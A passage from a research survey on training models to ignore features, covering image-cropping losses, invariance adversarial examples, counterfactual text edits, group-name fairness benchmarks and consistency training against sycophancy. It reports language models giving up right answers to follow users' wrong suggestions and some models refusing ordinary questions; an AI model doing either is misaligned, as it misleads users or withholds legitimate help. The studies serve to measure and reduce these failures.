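The 12.3% probably overstates the damage. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained five models each way and compared each model trained one way with each trained the other. Only 17 classes got worse in more than 70% of the 25 comparisons, and much of the rest could be chance variation between training runs. But "cassette player" and "maillot" lost accuracy every time, and the researchers could find no pattern in the classes that got worse.

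Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that many of the lost answers were not really wrong. ImageNet gives each image one label, even if the image shows several objects or two classes mean the same thing. For instance, it has one class called "maillot" and another called "maillot, tank suit", and reviewers who accepted one label for a photograph usually accepted the other. Stronger cropping had pushed the model towards one of the two names.

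The researchers therefore rescored their models with labels from an earlier project, in which people had listed every plausible answer for each image. Strong cropping lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes by an average of 5 points on the original labels, but only 1 point on the new ones. Accuracy on "barn spider" had seemed to fall from 63% to 47%, but on the new labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

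Some of the harm remained. The one-point figure is probably too low, because the researchers had picked those 50 classes by their loss on the old labels, which favours classes with ambiguous labels. Even on the new labels, 37 classes lost more than 4 points, though none lost more than 11. The researchers also sorted the confusions that cropping had made more common among the most affected classes, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable:

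| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Two names for the same thing | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

Only the third kind is harmless. A crop of a graduation photograph may contain only the mortarboard but keep the label "academic gown", so the model learns to label a mortarboard alone as "academic gown". Similarly, a close crop of a car may show little except a wheel. The model learns to label such pictures "car", and its accuracy on the class "wheel" falls.

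This explains why Balestriero and colleagues failed in 2022 when they tried to protect the harmed classes by not cropping their images. Their approach left cropped images of cars in the training data, labelled "car" even when they showed only a wheel. Kirichenko and colleagues instead cropped images less in the classes that the model had wrongly predicted, such as "car". The table shows accuracy on the original labels.

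| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes that attracted errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last policy recovered a little under half of the benefit that mild cropping would have given the harmed classes, with almost no harm to the others. It needs a set of models trained with different amounts of cropping, so that the developer can see which classes have more images wrongly assigned to them as the crops get tighter. The researchers recommend training at least one comparison model with milder alterations in any case.

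Cropping does harm sooner on datasets of simpler images. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, trained models on cropped versions of small pictures of clothing. Accuracy on coats began to drop from 86% when the crops removed a tenth of each side, and was close to zero when they removed 43%. Accuracy on sandals was still rising when the crops removed 36%, and reached 99.4% at that point. Part of the drop may be due to a difference in scale, because the models trained on enlarged crops but were tested on whole images, in which everything looks smaller. Cropping did less harm to a *vision transformer*, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, than to the older types.

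Random cropping fails almost entirely on handwritten digits. A cropped 8 can look like a 0, a 3 or a 9. *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping* (2026) reports that cropping reduced accuracy from over 99% to below 27%.

### Small changes to pixels

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image model give a different answer. To prevent this, developers train models to keep their answer as long as no pixel's value changes by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. They in effect declare every change within the limit irrelevant, whatever the change depicts.

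A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its answer when the right answer has changed. Write $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the label that people would give to image $x$. An *invariance-based adversarial example* is an altered image $x^*$ with

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the idea without the third condition. They built a network that can run backwards, from its output to the image, and split the output into the numbers that determine the class and the remaining numbers. They then combined the class numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first.

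No overseer had asked for this invariance. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the label, which it can do from a few reliable features while ignoring others that also bear on the label. The researchers' remedy adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the unused numbers, and trains the network to make those predictions fail. This forces information about the label into the part that determines the class. A model can therefore ignore something important even if its developer never called it irrelevant, which makes it harder to blame any particular case on the developer's judgment.

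*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* tests invariance to features that overseers have declared irrelevant. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had published a handwritten-digit classifier that provably labels 87% of test images correctly and keeps those labels as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To attack the model, a program took a digit, found the most similar image of a different digit (allowing for small shifts and rotations), and moved each pixel's value towards that image's within the limit. One of the researchers also altered images by hand in an editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed in with untouched digits.

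People saw a different digit from the original in 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The certified classifier gave 96% of the automatic images their original label, so it agreed with people on only about 60% of them (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made images.

These figures mostly measure how often the alteration turned one digit into another. A classifier that never changed its answer would score 63% and 12%, so the figures don't estimate errors on ordinary handwriting. But they do undermine the guarantee, because the proof, though correct, covers images that people read as a different digit, and for those images it guarantees a wrong answer.

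A model with no special training did better on this test than five models built to resist small changes, but worse on the usual one. Among the automatically generated images that people relabelled, it matched their labels 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for the other five. On the usual test, in which the researchers altered images to fool a classifier without changing the digit, it got every image wrong.

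A better definition of "small" might seem to solve the problem. The researchers prove that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Call a measure of distance aligned with human judgment if, for every image $x$,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2)$$

whenever $x_1$ belongs to the same class as $x$ and $x_2$ does not. Anyone who had such a measure could store a single labelled example of each digit and give every new image the label of the nearest one. That label would always be right, because the stored 3 is closer to any other 3 than a stored 5 or 8 can be. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two images as 0 if they have the same class and 1 if they don't, and this measure is aligned.

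The definition is very demanding, so the proof does not rule out imperfect measures that are still useful. It does show that a single limit on pixel changes must be wrong in some cases. In the paper's example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the pixels by the same total amount as adding a faint random speckle to the whole picture, so a limit loose enough to cover the speckle also covers the pineapple.

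Lowering the limit did not remove the problem in the digit experiments. Even models trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered images than the ordinary model did. The researchers offered a plausible explanation for why such models do well on normal tests. In this collection of digits, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes hardly affect that number. A model that relies on it can pass every test on similar images, even though the number of bright pixels is not what makes a digit an 8.

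As a partial remedy, the researchers trained models on shifted and rotated digits along with the pixel changes. A model that has to recognise an 8 in many positions has fewer such substitutes to rely on. Learning to ignore shifts and rotations, which really were irrelevant, made the models miss fewer changes that mattered, and they agreed with people more often. Those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the ordinary model.

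These results are from 2020 and concern images of digits, the only images for which anyone could then build models that strongly resisted small changes. The goldfinch example shows that the argument also applies to photographs, but the researchers did not measure the effect in them.

### Better results from wrong labels

*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) argues that alterations that change the right answer can help, although they have so far looked like mistakes a careful developer would avoid. It also argues that the benefits of altered copies may have little to do with correct invariances.

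Their case rests partly on what developers already do. Developers who wanted a model to ignore colour completely could convert every image to greyscale, which is simpler and works perfectly. Instead, they recolour images at random because they want the model to keep some information about colour. Nobody would want complete invariance to brightness either, since repeated darkening turns every photograph black and the model would have to treat them all as the same.

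Their explanation is that models tend to learn the easiest feature and neglect the rest. Destroying that feature in some copies of an image forces the model to learn other features, while the copies that keep it still let the model learn it too. They tested this on small photographs with a digit printed over them. An encoder had to learn features that could later be used to name both the object and the digit. A second network learned to alter the images in whatever way made the encoder's job hardest, and it often made the digits unreadable by scribbling over them.

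| Images | Later task | Learned alterations | Standard alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with digits | Object | 69.3% | 58.8% |
| Photograph with digits | Digit | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| Photograph with letters | Object | 71.9% | 74.8% |
| Photograph with letters | Letter | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| Photograph alone | Object | 84.5% | 86.2% |

The learned alterations destroyed digits, yet the encoder trained with them read digits better than the one trained with the standard alterations. The learned alterations did slightly worse on plain photographs, so they are not better in general. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of destroying labels, because the learned alterations also adapt to the data in other ways, while experts designed the standard ones for photographs without digits. The paper's theoretical section supports the explanation more directly by showing that, in a simple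 linear model, adding noise to the easiest feature can make the encoder learn the other features faster.

Later research fits this account. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) shows in theory that a network trained with labels learns more varied features when altering the images sometimes removes a meaningful one. In *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025), cropping was the most useful alteration for two tasks that depend on particular objects, even though some crops leave the object out. The ImageNet experiment also fits. Cropping added more than six points of accuracy, but Bouchacourt and colleagues found that it barely made the network's representations more stable as an image grew or shrank.

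Tamkin's argument is compatible with the losses on flowers and coloured balls. Removing a feature from some copies of an image can make a model learn more, but if the feature is removed from nearly all of them, training does little to make the model use it. The robot's training images had hues drawn from the whole colour wheel, so almost no image kept its true hue. Average accuracy can rise in either case, so a better score doesn't show whether colour is irrelevant.

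### Was texture a shortcut?

Researchers can also misjudge which features a model uses, and then train it to ignore the wrong ones. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified the images by shape, while networks mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that image networks rely too much on texture, and some developed training methods to suppress that reliance.

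*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes several flaws in that test. The "texture" included colours and pieces of outline, and it filled the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to detect. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

In their own test, they removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They smoothed images to remove texture, or cut them into a grid and shuffled the pieces to break up shape. A coarse grid disturbs the overall outline, while a fine one also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a handle. A standard older network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without the overall outline, but only 28% without local shape, compared with 76% for people.

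The same network with modern training kept 62%, and a newer design kept 65%. Models trained on images together with text came closest to people. Newer training therefore seems to have made networks less dependent on a single kind of feature, which is some reason for optimism about current models. The older network's 28% may exaggerate its weakness, though, because shuffling the pieces creates sharp false edges that no training photograph contains.

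Compared with models for everyday photographs, models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and models for medical images relied more on colour. If a developer had accepted the earlier conclusion and trained a satellite model to ignore texture, the model would have lost one of its main sources of information.

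## What happened when language models were taught which words and groups to ignore?

When editors change a text as little as possible to reverse its label, they can make the words they leave alone look irrelevant, like the repeat viewing in the invented film review. Developers also deliberately declare some words irrelevant, especially the names of social groups.

### Edits that change one word

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, measured what models lose when editors change only some of the words that matter. In their example, a model has to decide whether a sentence follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, so the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows. An editor turns that sentence into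 a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking".

A simple model trained on this pair would give all the weight to the verb and none to "two", because "two" appears once with each label. It would miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something", where only the number is wrong. Unedited examples might have taught it to compare the numbers.

Joshi and He show the same effect in a linear model with three groups of features: robust features that editors change ($x_{r1}$), robust features that they leave alone ($x_{r2}$), and spurious features ($x_s$). The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each group equals $y$ times a fixed vector ($\mu_{r1}$, $\mu_{r2}$ or $\mu_s$) plus random noise. The robust features together carry as much signal as the spurious ones, and both signals have size 1. Write $a = \|\mu_{r1}\|^2$ for the part of the robust signal that editors change.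 With unlimited data, training by least squares gives these weights:

- with no edits, $\tfrac13(\mu_{r1}, \mu_{r2}, \mu_s)$, so the model relies partly on the spurious features;
- with edits to every robust feature, $\tfrac12(\mu_{r1}, \mu_{r2}, 0)$, which is the ideal;
- with edits to $x_{r1}$ only, $\tfrac{1}{1+a}(\mu_{r1}, 0, 0)$, so the model ignores the spurious features and also the robust ones that nobody edited.

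The test data have random spurious features, and the error is the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions. With no edits it is $1/6$. With partial edits it is

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

which is greater than $1/6$ when $a < 1/2$. Partial editing is therefore worse than none if editors change less than half of the robust signal. At $a = 1/4$ the error is 0.30, nearly double that of the unedited model, and at $a = 3/4$ it is only 0.07. (The paper gives the threshold as about 0.767, but its proof leaves out the correlation between the two groups of robust features, which arises because both depend on the label. Including it gives $1/2$.)

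For their main experiment, Joshi and He took edits that crowdworkers had made to sentences like the one about the children, and sorted them by type. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 700 original examples and 700 edited versions, all with the same type of edit. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 unedited examples. The table shows accuracy (%) on test sets that each contain one type of edit.

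| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Quantities | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on word swaps or insertions did best on the type of edit they had seen, and mostly did worse on the other types than the model trained on unedited data. The largest drop was on negations, where the model trained on insertions scored 55.0% and the one trained on unedited data scored 69.3%. That test set has only 80 examples, so the difference is about 11 answers. When the researchers repeated the comparison with different samples of the data, the gap shrank from 14.3 points to nine.

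The loss also depends on how much of the training data is edited. When edits made up only a tenth of 7,000 training examples, the model trained with insertions and the model trained without edits both got 77.3% of the negations right. The unedited examples had presumably kept the other features useful. Edits also made up a small part of the training data in a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and accuracy on unseen types fell by at most a few points. Some models improved, and training with word swaps raised accuracy on quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%.

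Joshi and He recommend more varied edits. They support this with an experiment in which they kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on a different collection of sentences rose as they added types. But insertions had generalised poorly in the main experiment, so part of the gain may have come from replacing them with better types.

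Collecting more edits of the usual kind did not help as much. Past about 2,000 examples, models trained on unedited sentences overtook those trained on edited ones, probably because crowdworkers kept making the same few kinds of change. The researchers suggest having a language model blank out different parts of a sentence and propose replacements, which people would then label.

Repetitive edits can also reinforce a shortcut. The crowdworkers often produced contradictions by adding a word such as "not", which strengthened the original data's link between negation and contradiction. On sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with unedited data to 55.7% with edited data.

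Edits that keep the label can also teach a model to ignore less than the overseer wants. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, describe a model that should rate a review's helpfulness regardless of whether the writer liked the product. An editor sees a cheerful review, assumes the writer liked the product, and writes a gloomy version. But a sarcastic reviewer might sound cheerful about a product they disliked and neutral about one they liked. The editor never writes the neutral version, so the model may still respond to a neutral tone. Mouli and colleagues propose giving editors several plausible readings of each text, though they did not test this with real editors.

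### Swapping the name of a group

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a toxic comment detector that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. To prevent this, they proposed a form of counterfactual invariance, requiring that swapping one group's name for another change the score by no more than a small tolerance.

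The rule is clearly right for that pair of sentences but wrong for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because people online often use the first as an insult and not the second. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*. Some of the Wikipedia comments in Khani and Liang's study were of this kind.

Garg and colleagues wanted to exempt these pairs, but had no list of them. They reasoned that a harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it names, whereas a comment that is toxic because it attacks one vulnerable group may become harmless when the name changes. They therefore trained one version of their model with the rule applied only to harmless comments. Its loss was

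$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x\ \text{harmless}} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|g(x) - g(x')| ,$$

where $J$ is the ordinary classification loss on a comment $x$ with label $y$, $x'$ is a version of $x$ that names a different group, $f$ is the model's score, and $g$ is that score before the model converts it to a probability.

The exemption for toxic comments failed. The average difference in score between swapped versions fell from 0.140 to 0.012 on harmless comments, as intended, but it also fell from 0.241 to 0.029 on toxic comments, even though the penalty did not apply to them.

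The model's internal representations help explain this. With a stronger penalty, the average similarity between its representations of different group names rose from 0.25 to 0.81, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The model learned to treat the names as nearly the same word in harmless comments, so it could hardly tell them apart in toxic ones. Even when an overseer trains a model to ignore a feature only in the right cases, the model can therefore learn to ignore it in all cases.

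The researchers then compared the ordinary model with one that had a strong penalty on all comments. Among toxic comments that named a group, the penalised model missed 83 that the ordinary model had caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. The penalised model also caught 20 that the ordinary model had missed, none of them asymmetric. So mistaken invariance accounts for perhaps a third of the new misses.

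The problem did not show up in the usual measure of performance. For every method, the probability that a model scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one was between 0.962 and 0.964.

A worse model can also get a perfect result on a swap test. Garg and colleagues replaced every group name with the same marker, so sentences that differed only in the group named got identical scores. The resulting model rated both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" 61% likely to be toxic.

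### Questions where groups differ

Many fairness tests for language models, like this swap test, count any difference between groups as a fault. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward treating groups identically. A model that never distinguished between groups could get a perfect score on those 32.

Their own benchmark has 16,000 questions, split evenly into eight parts. In half of each part's questions, the right answer depends on a difference between groups, and in the other half, the groups should be treated the same. Four parts cover facts about religion in different countries, the make-up of occupations, American law, and grounds for asylum. The other four cover value judgments about which assumptions about people are more harmful, which phrases are more harmful, when affirmative action is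 appropriate, and who may take part in which cultural practices.

One of the legal questions is about a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The model has to say which headpiece the store could refuse to let an interviewee wear: a baseball cap, a hijab, or neither because both have the same status. The right answer is the cap, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. The store may have to make an exception for the hijab but not for the cap, so a model that treats all headpieces alike gets the law wrong.

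For the 1,000 questions in a part where groups differ, let $A$ be the number on which the model picks the right group, $B$ the number on which it picks the wrong group, and $C$ the number on which it treats the groups alike. For the other 1,000, let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers on which it wrongly picks the first or the second group. The two measures are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}.$$

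DiffAware, for "difference awareness", is the share of real differences that the model recognises. CtxtAware, for "contextual awareness", falls when the model distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions in the first half and wrongly singles out a group in 200 questions in the second. Its DiffAware is 0.6 and its CtxtAware is $600/800 = 0.75$. A model that recognised every real difference but also singled out a group in every question in the second half would have a DiffAware of 1 and a CtxtAware of 0.5. Random guessing gives a third on both.

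Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024. The two that did best on older fairness benchmarks, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on those benchmarks but rarely passed 0.75 on either of the new measures. The researchers also used prompts from earlier research to tell three of the larger models to give unbiased answers. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. The main exception was the asylum questions, perhaps because models told to be fair granted asylum to one group rather than denying it to both.

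### Training or prompting?

The results with these prompts don't show what training did to the models. One prompt stated that the law forbade the model to consider any protected characteristic, so a model that ignored sex was following an instruction. The scores without such prompts reflect training, but they can't show which part of training caused the errors. Developers may have rewarded the model for treating groups alike, or the model may not know relevant facts, such as how many Christians live in Togo.

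Wang and colleagues suspect that the stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour contributes to low DiffAware scores. Models with better general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores, so a lack of knowledge does not seem to fully explain the low scores. This evidence is weak at best because it comes from only ten models.

*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and changed the training itself. It asked models only to judge whether the right answer depends on a difference between groups, and to explain why. Before the extra training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (a small model from 2024) said yes in 88.6% of its usable answers, although only about half of the questions called for it. The usable answers exclude the 26.8% of its responses that were refusals or too vague to count. The model seems to have noticed that a question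 mentioned groups without being able to tell when that mattered.

Pan and colleagues then trained the model on correct judgments with explanations from another model. Together with a later repair stage, this training raised accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%, counting unusable responses as wrong. All of the gain came from questions where groups should get the same treatment, where accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%. Accuracy on the other questions stayed at about 65%.

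The first stage of training also led the model to add prejudiced claims to some correct answers. In the paper's example, the original model wrongly answers that a Catholic diocese is not allowed to prefer Catholic candidates when hiring a director of religious education. After the first stage, the model gives the right answer but adds that Catholics have a superior understanding of morality. A second stage, which used safer explanations for such cases, reduced the number of these responses by 72.6%.

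The model also improved outside the benchmark, on 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education. The share of responses that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. Training can therefore teach a model a lot about when groups differ. But Pan and colleagues started with a model that was already trained, so their experiment cannot show how it came to make its original mistakes.

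### Newer models

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested more recent models on a sample of all eight parts. They asked each question in 22 formats, changing details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers and whether the model gave its reasons before or after its answer. The table shows the lowest and highest DiffAware scores across the formats.

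| Part | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion by country | 0.20–0.30 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Make-up of occupations | 0.85–0.90 | 0.62–0.87 |
| American law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Grounds for asylum | 0.46–0.68 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Harmful assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Harmful phrases | 0.26–0.55 | 0.34–0.58 |
| Affirmative action | 0.70–0.88 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Cultural practices | 0.47–0.61 | 0.68–0.85 |

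Both models reached 0.75 on the legal questions in every format, so the 2024 finding no longer holds in every case. They still did poorly on harmful assumptions and phrases. They did worse than guessing on religion, perhaps because they did not know the percentages and tended to answer that two countries were about equal.

The format alone can change a model's apparent fairness. Gemma-2 9B, one of the two "fairest" models in the 2024 tests, scored from 0.02 to 0.83 on affirmative action depending on the format. Tang and colleagues conclude that question-and-answer tests measure fairness unreliably. Their results are a good reason to distrust any small difference between two models measured with a single format.

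In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the prompting experiment in October 2026 on the four parts about values. After a model's first answer, they asked it to make sure its answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes, then asked the question again. The table shows DiffAware (%) before and after this request for the three newest models they tested.

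| Part | GPT-5.6-Luna | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 → 0.0 | 38.2 → 39.4 | 42.2 → 6.5 |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1 → 8.9 | 13.1 → 50.5 | 49.7 → 26.0 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 → 4.8 | 11.8 → 5.1 | 29.2 → 20.4 |
| Cultural practices | 39.8 → 2.1 | 55.8 → 28.4 | 62.7 → 24.0 |

The score fell in ten of the twelve cases, often to nearly zero. Some of the drop may come from asking the question twice, which can make a model change its first answer however the question is worded. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so the results may not apply to conversations where they can reason first.

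### When encouragement goes too far

A request for unbiased answers may suppress real differences between groups, so in 2024 Wang and colleagues asked models to notice those differences, to see whether this would bring them back. DiffAware rose, but CtxtAware fell because the models also distinguished between groups that they should have treated alike.

Zhang and colleagues tried a more careful approach. They think current models can recognise differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. They therefore ask first whether group membership is relevant in the case, and then ask the original question.

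This method gave the highest DiffAware score of the five compared in 28 of 40 combinations of model and part. For GPT-5.6-Luna on harmful assumptions, accuracy over both kinds of question rose from 57% to 69%. On affirmative action, its DiffAware score rose from 77% to 90%, but that accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. In the first step, it had judged group membership relevant in 97% of the affirmative-action questions, although it was relevant in only half.

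Better judgment in the first step doesn't always explain the gains either. GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware on harmful phrases was 43.9% when the researchers replaced its first answer, about whether the groups differed, with the correct one, and 42.7% when they replaced it with the wrong one. Whether that answer was correct made almost no difference there, so something else about the two-step procedure must have helped.

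Zhang and colleagues also looked inside seven smaller models for evidence of a built-in preference for equal treatment. They inserted labels meaning "groups differ" or "treat alike" into otherwise identical prompts and recorded which internal units responded more to each. When they then asked the questions without these labels, the "treat alike" units were more active in over 70% of cases in six of the seven models. This fits their account, but because they selected the units by their response to the two labels, the units may partly reflect the labels themselves.

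A deeper objection is that half of the benchmark's answers depend on values that people dispute. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of management analysts who are Black, who are white, or neither. The benchmark's answer is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented in that job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "neither" even if they knew the figures. A model that gives this answer may be applying a different principle of fairness, so a low score on this part is not evidence of a mistaken invariance.

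Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of these values, and they advise users to choose the parts that suit their purpose rather than average across all eight. The parts about facts are harder to dispute, though the legal ones hold only for the United States as of the end of 2024. Prompts that asked for unbiased answers still did some damage on these factual parts, though less than on the others. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, when given such a prompt, answer that neither sex was.

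## Does a chatbot trained to ignore users' hints also ignore correct ones?

Language models often give up a right answer when a user suggests a wrong one, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Consistency training deals with this by treating the suggestion as irrelevant, and some researchers define sycophancy the same way. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a model's answers to two prompts that mean the same thing except for the preference the user reveals, and count any difference in meaning between the answers as a failure. This definition treats "I think the answer is B" as information about the user that is irrelevant to the question. But users sometimes know the answer, and then their opinion is evidence about it.

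In October 2025, Irpan and colleagues reported how well two kinds of consistency training work against wrong suggestions. BCT trains the model's output, and ACT trains its internal activations. The researchers added a user's suggested answer to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and counted how often each model avoided that answer.

| Model | Avoided the suggestion (%) | After ACT | After BCT |
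|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini, which had less room to improve, gained at most 3. Accuracy on the same questions without suggestions changed by at most 2.5 points. No model could be expected to reach 100%, because models sometimes choose the suggested answer by mistake even when the suggestion doesn't influence them. When the researchers replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations on the whole prompt with those from the clean prompt, it still gave the suggested answer 14% of the time.

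The suggestion was wrong in every question of this test, so a model that had learned to ignore users' opinions altogether would have done very well. The test would not have shown that the model also ignored correct suggestions.

### What a hint is worth

A *selective* model resists a cue when it is wrong and still follows it when it is right. This may seem impossible when the cue comes without evidence, since "I believe the answer is B" reads the same either way. But a model usually has some idea of the answer already, and it can weigh the cue against that. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, use Bayes' rule to describe how. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the model gives option $a$ without the cue, let $K$ be the number of options, and suppose the user names the right option with probability $r$. After a cue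 that names option $h$, the probability of each option should be proportional to

$$p(a)\cdot r \ \text{ if } a = h, \qquad p(a)\cdot\frac{1-r}{K-1} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose there are four options and users are right 80% of the time. A cue for B then multiplies the odds of B by 12. If the model was unsure, with 40% on A and 20% on each of the others, B rises to 75% and the model should follow the cue. If it was 97% sure of A, with 1% on each of the others, B rises only to about 11% and the model should stay with A. This assumes that the model's probabilities are a fair measure of what it knows. Ignoring every cue is the best policy only if users are right 25% of the time, no better than chance, because the cue then changes nothing.

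### Four methods on the same questions

Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with four kinds of consistency training. Besides BCT and ACT, they used:

- Attention Consistency Training (AttCT), which Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. It trains the model to distribute its attention over the prompt as it would without the cue.
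- rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), from Imran and colleagues. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for some answers over others, until adding the cue hardly changes how often the model picks the cued letter.

All four methods used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment.

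As intended, all four methods made both models less likely to adopt wrong suggestions. On new questions that Gemma answered correctly by itself, it switched to a wrong suggestion 49% of the time before training and 9% to 26% of the time afterwards, depending on the method. For Llama, the rate fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%. RMCT reduced the rate most for both models. The methods worked less well against five kinds of cue that were not in the training data, such as a distracting fact about the cued option, and BCT gave Llama no real protection against these.

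To test selectivity, the researchers took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. They added a cue for either the right answer or a wrong answer that the model would not have chosen on its own. The table shows how often the model gave the cued answer when the cue appeared somewhere before the answer options.

| Model and method | Correct cue (%) | Wrong cue (%) |
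|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Llama, RMCT | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Before training, both models followed correct cues slightly more often than wrong ones, so they were using a little of their own knowledge. After training, they followed both kinds far less, and by about the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 points. Gemma with RMCT is a partial exception, since the few cues it still followed were more often correct.

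In a broader comparison, Gupta and colleagues placed cues at four positions in the prompt. They measured how much each method reduced the influence of wrong cues on questions the model could answer by itself, and of correct cues on questions it couldn't. They had decided to call a method selective if the reduction for correct cues was at most half the reduction for wrong ones. With ACT, AttCT and RMCT, it was instead 1.10 to 1.32 times as large for Gemma and 1.24 to 1.36 times as large for Llama. For Llama with BCT the ratio was 3.55, but mainly because BCT barely reduced the influence of wrong cues there (by 4 points, against 15 for correct ones).

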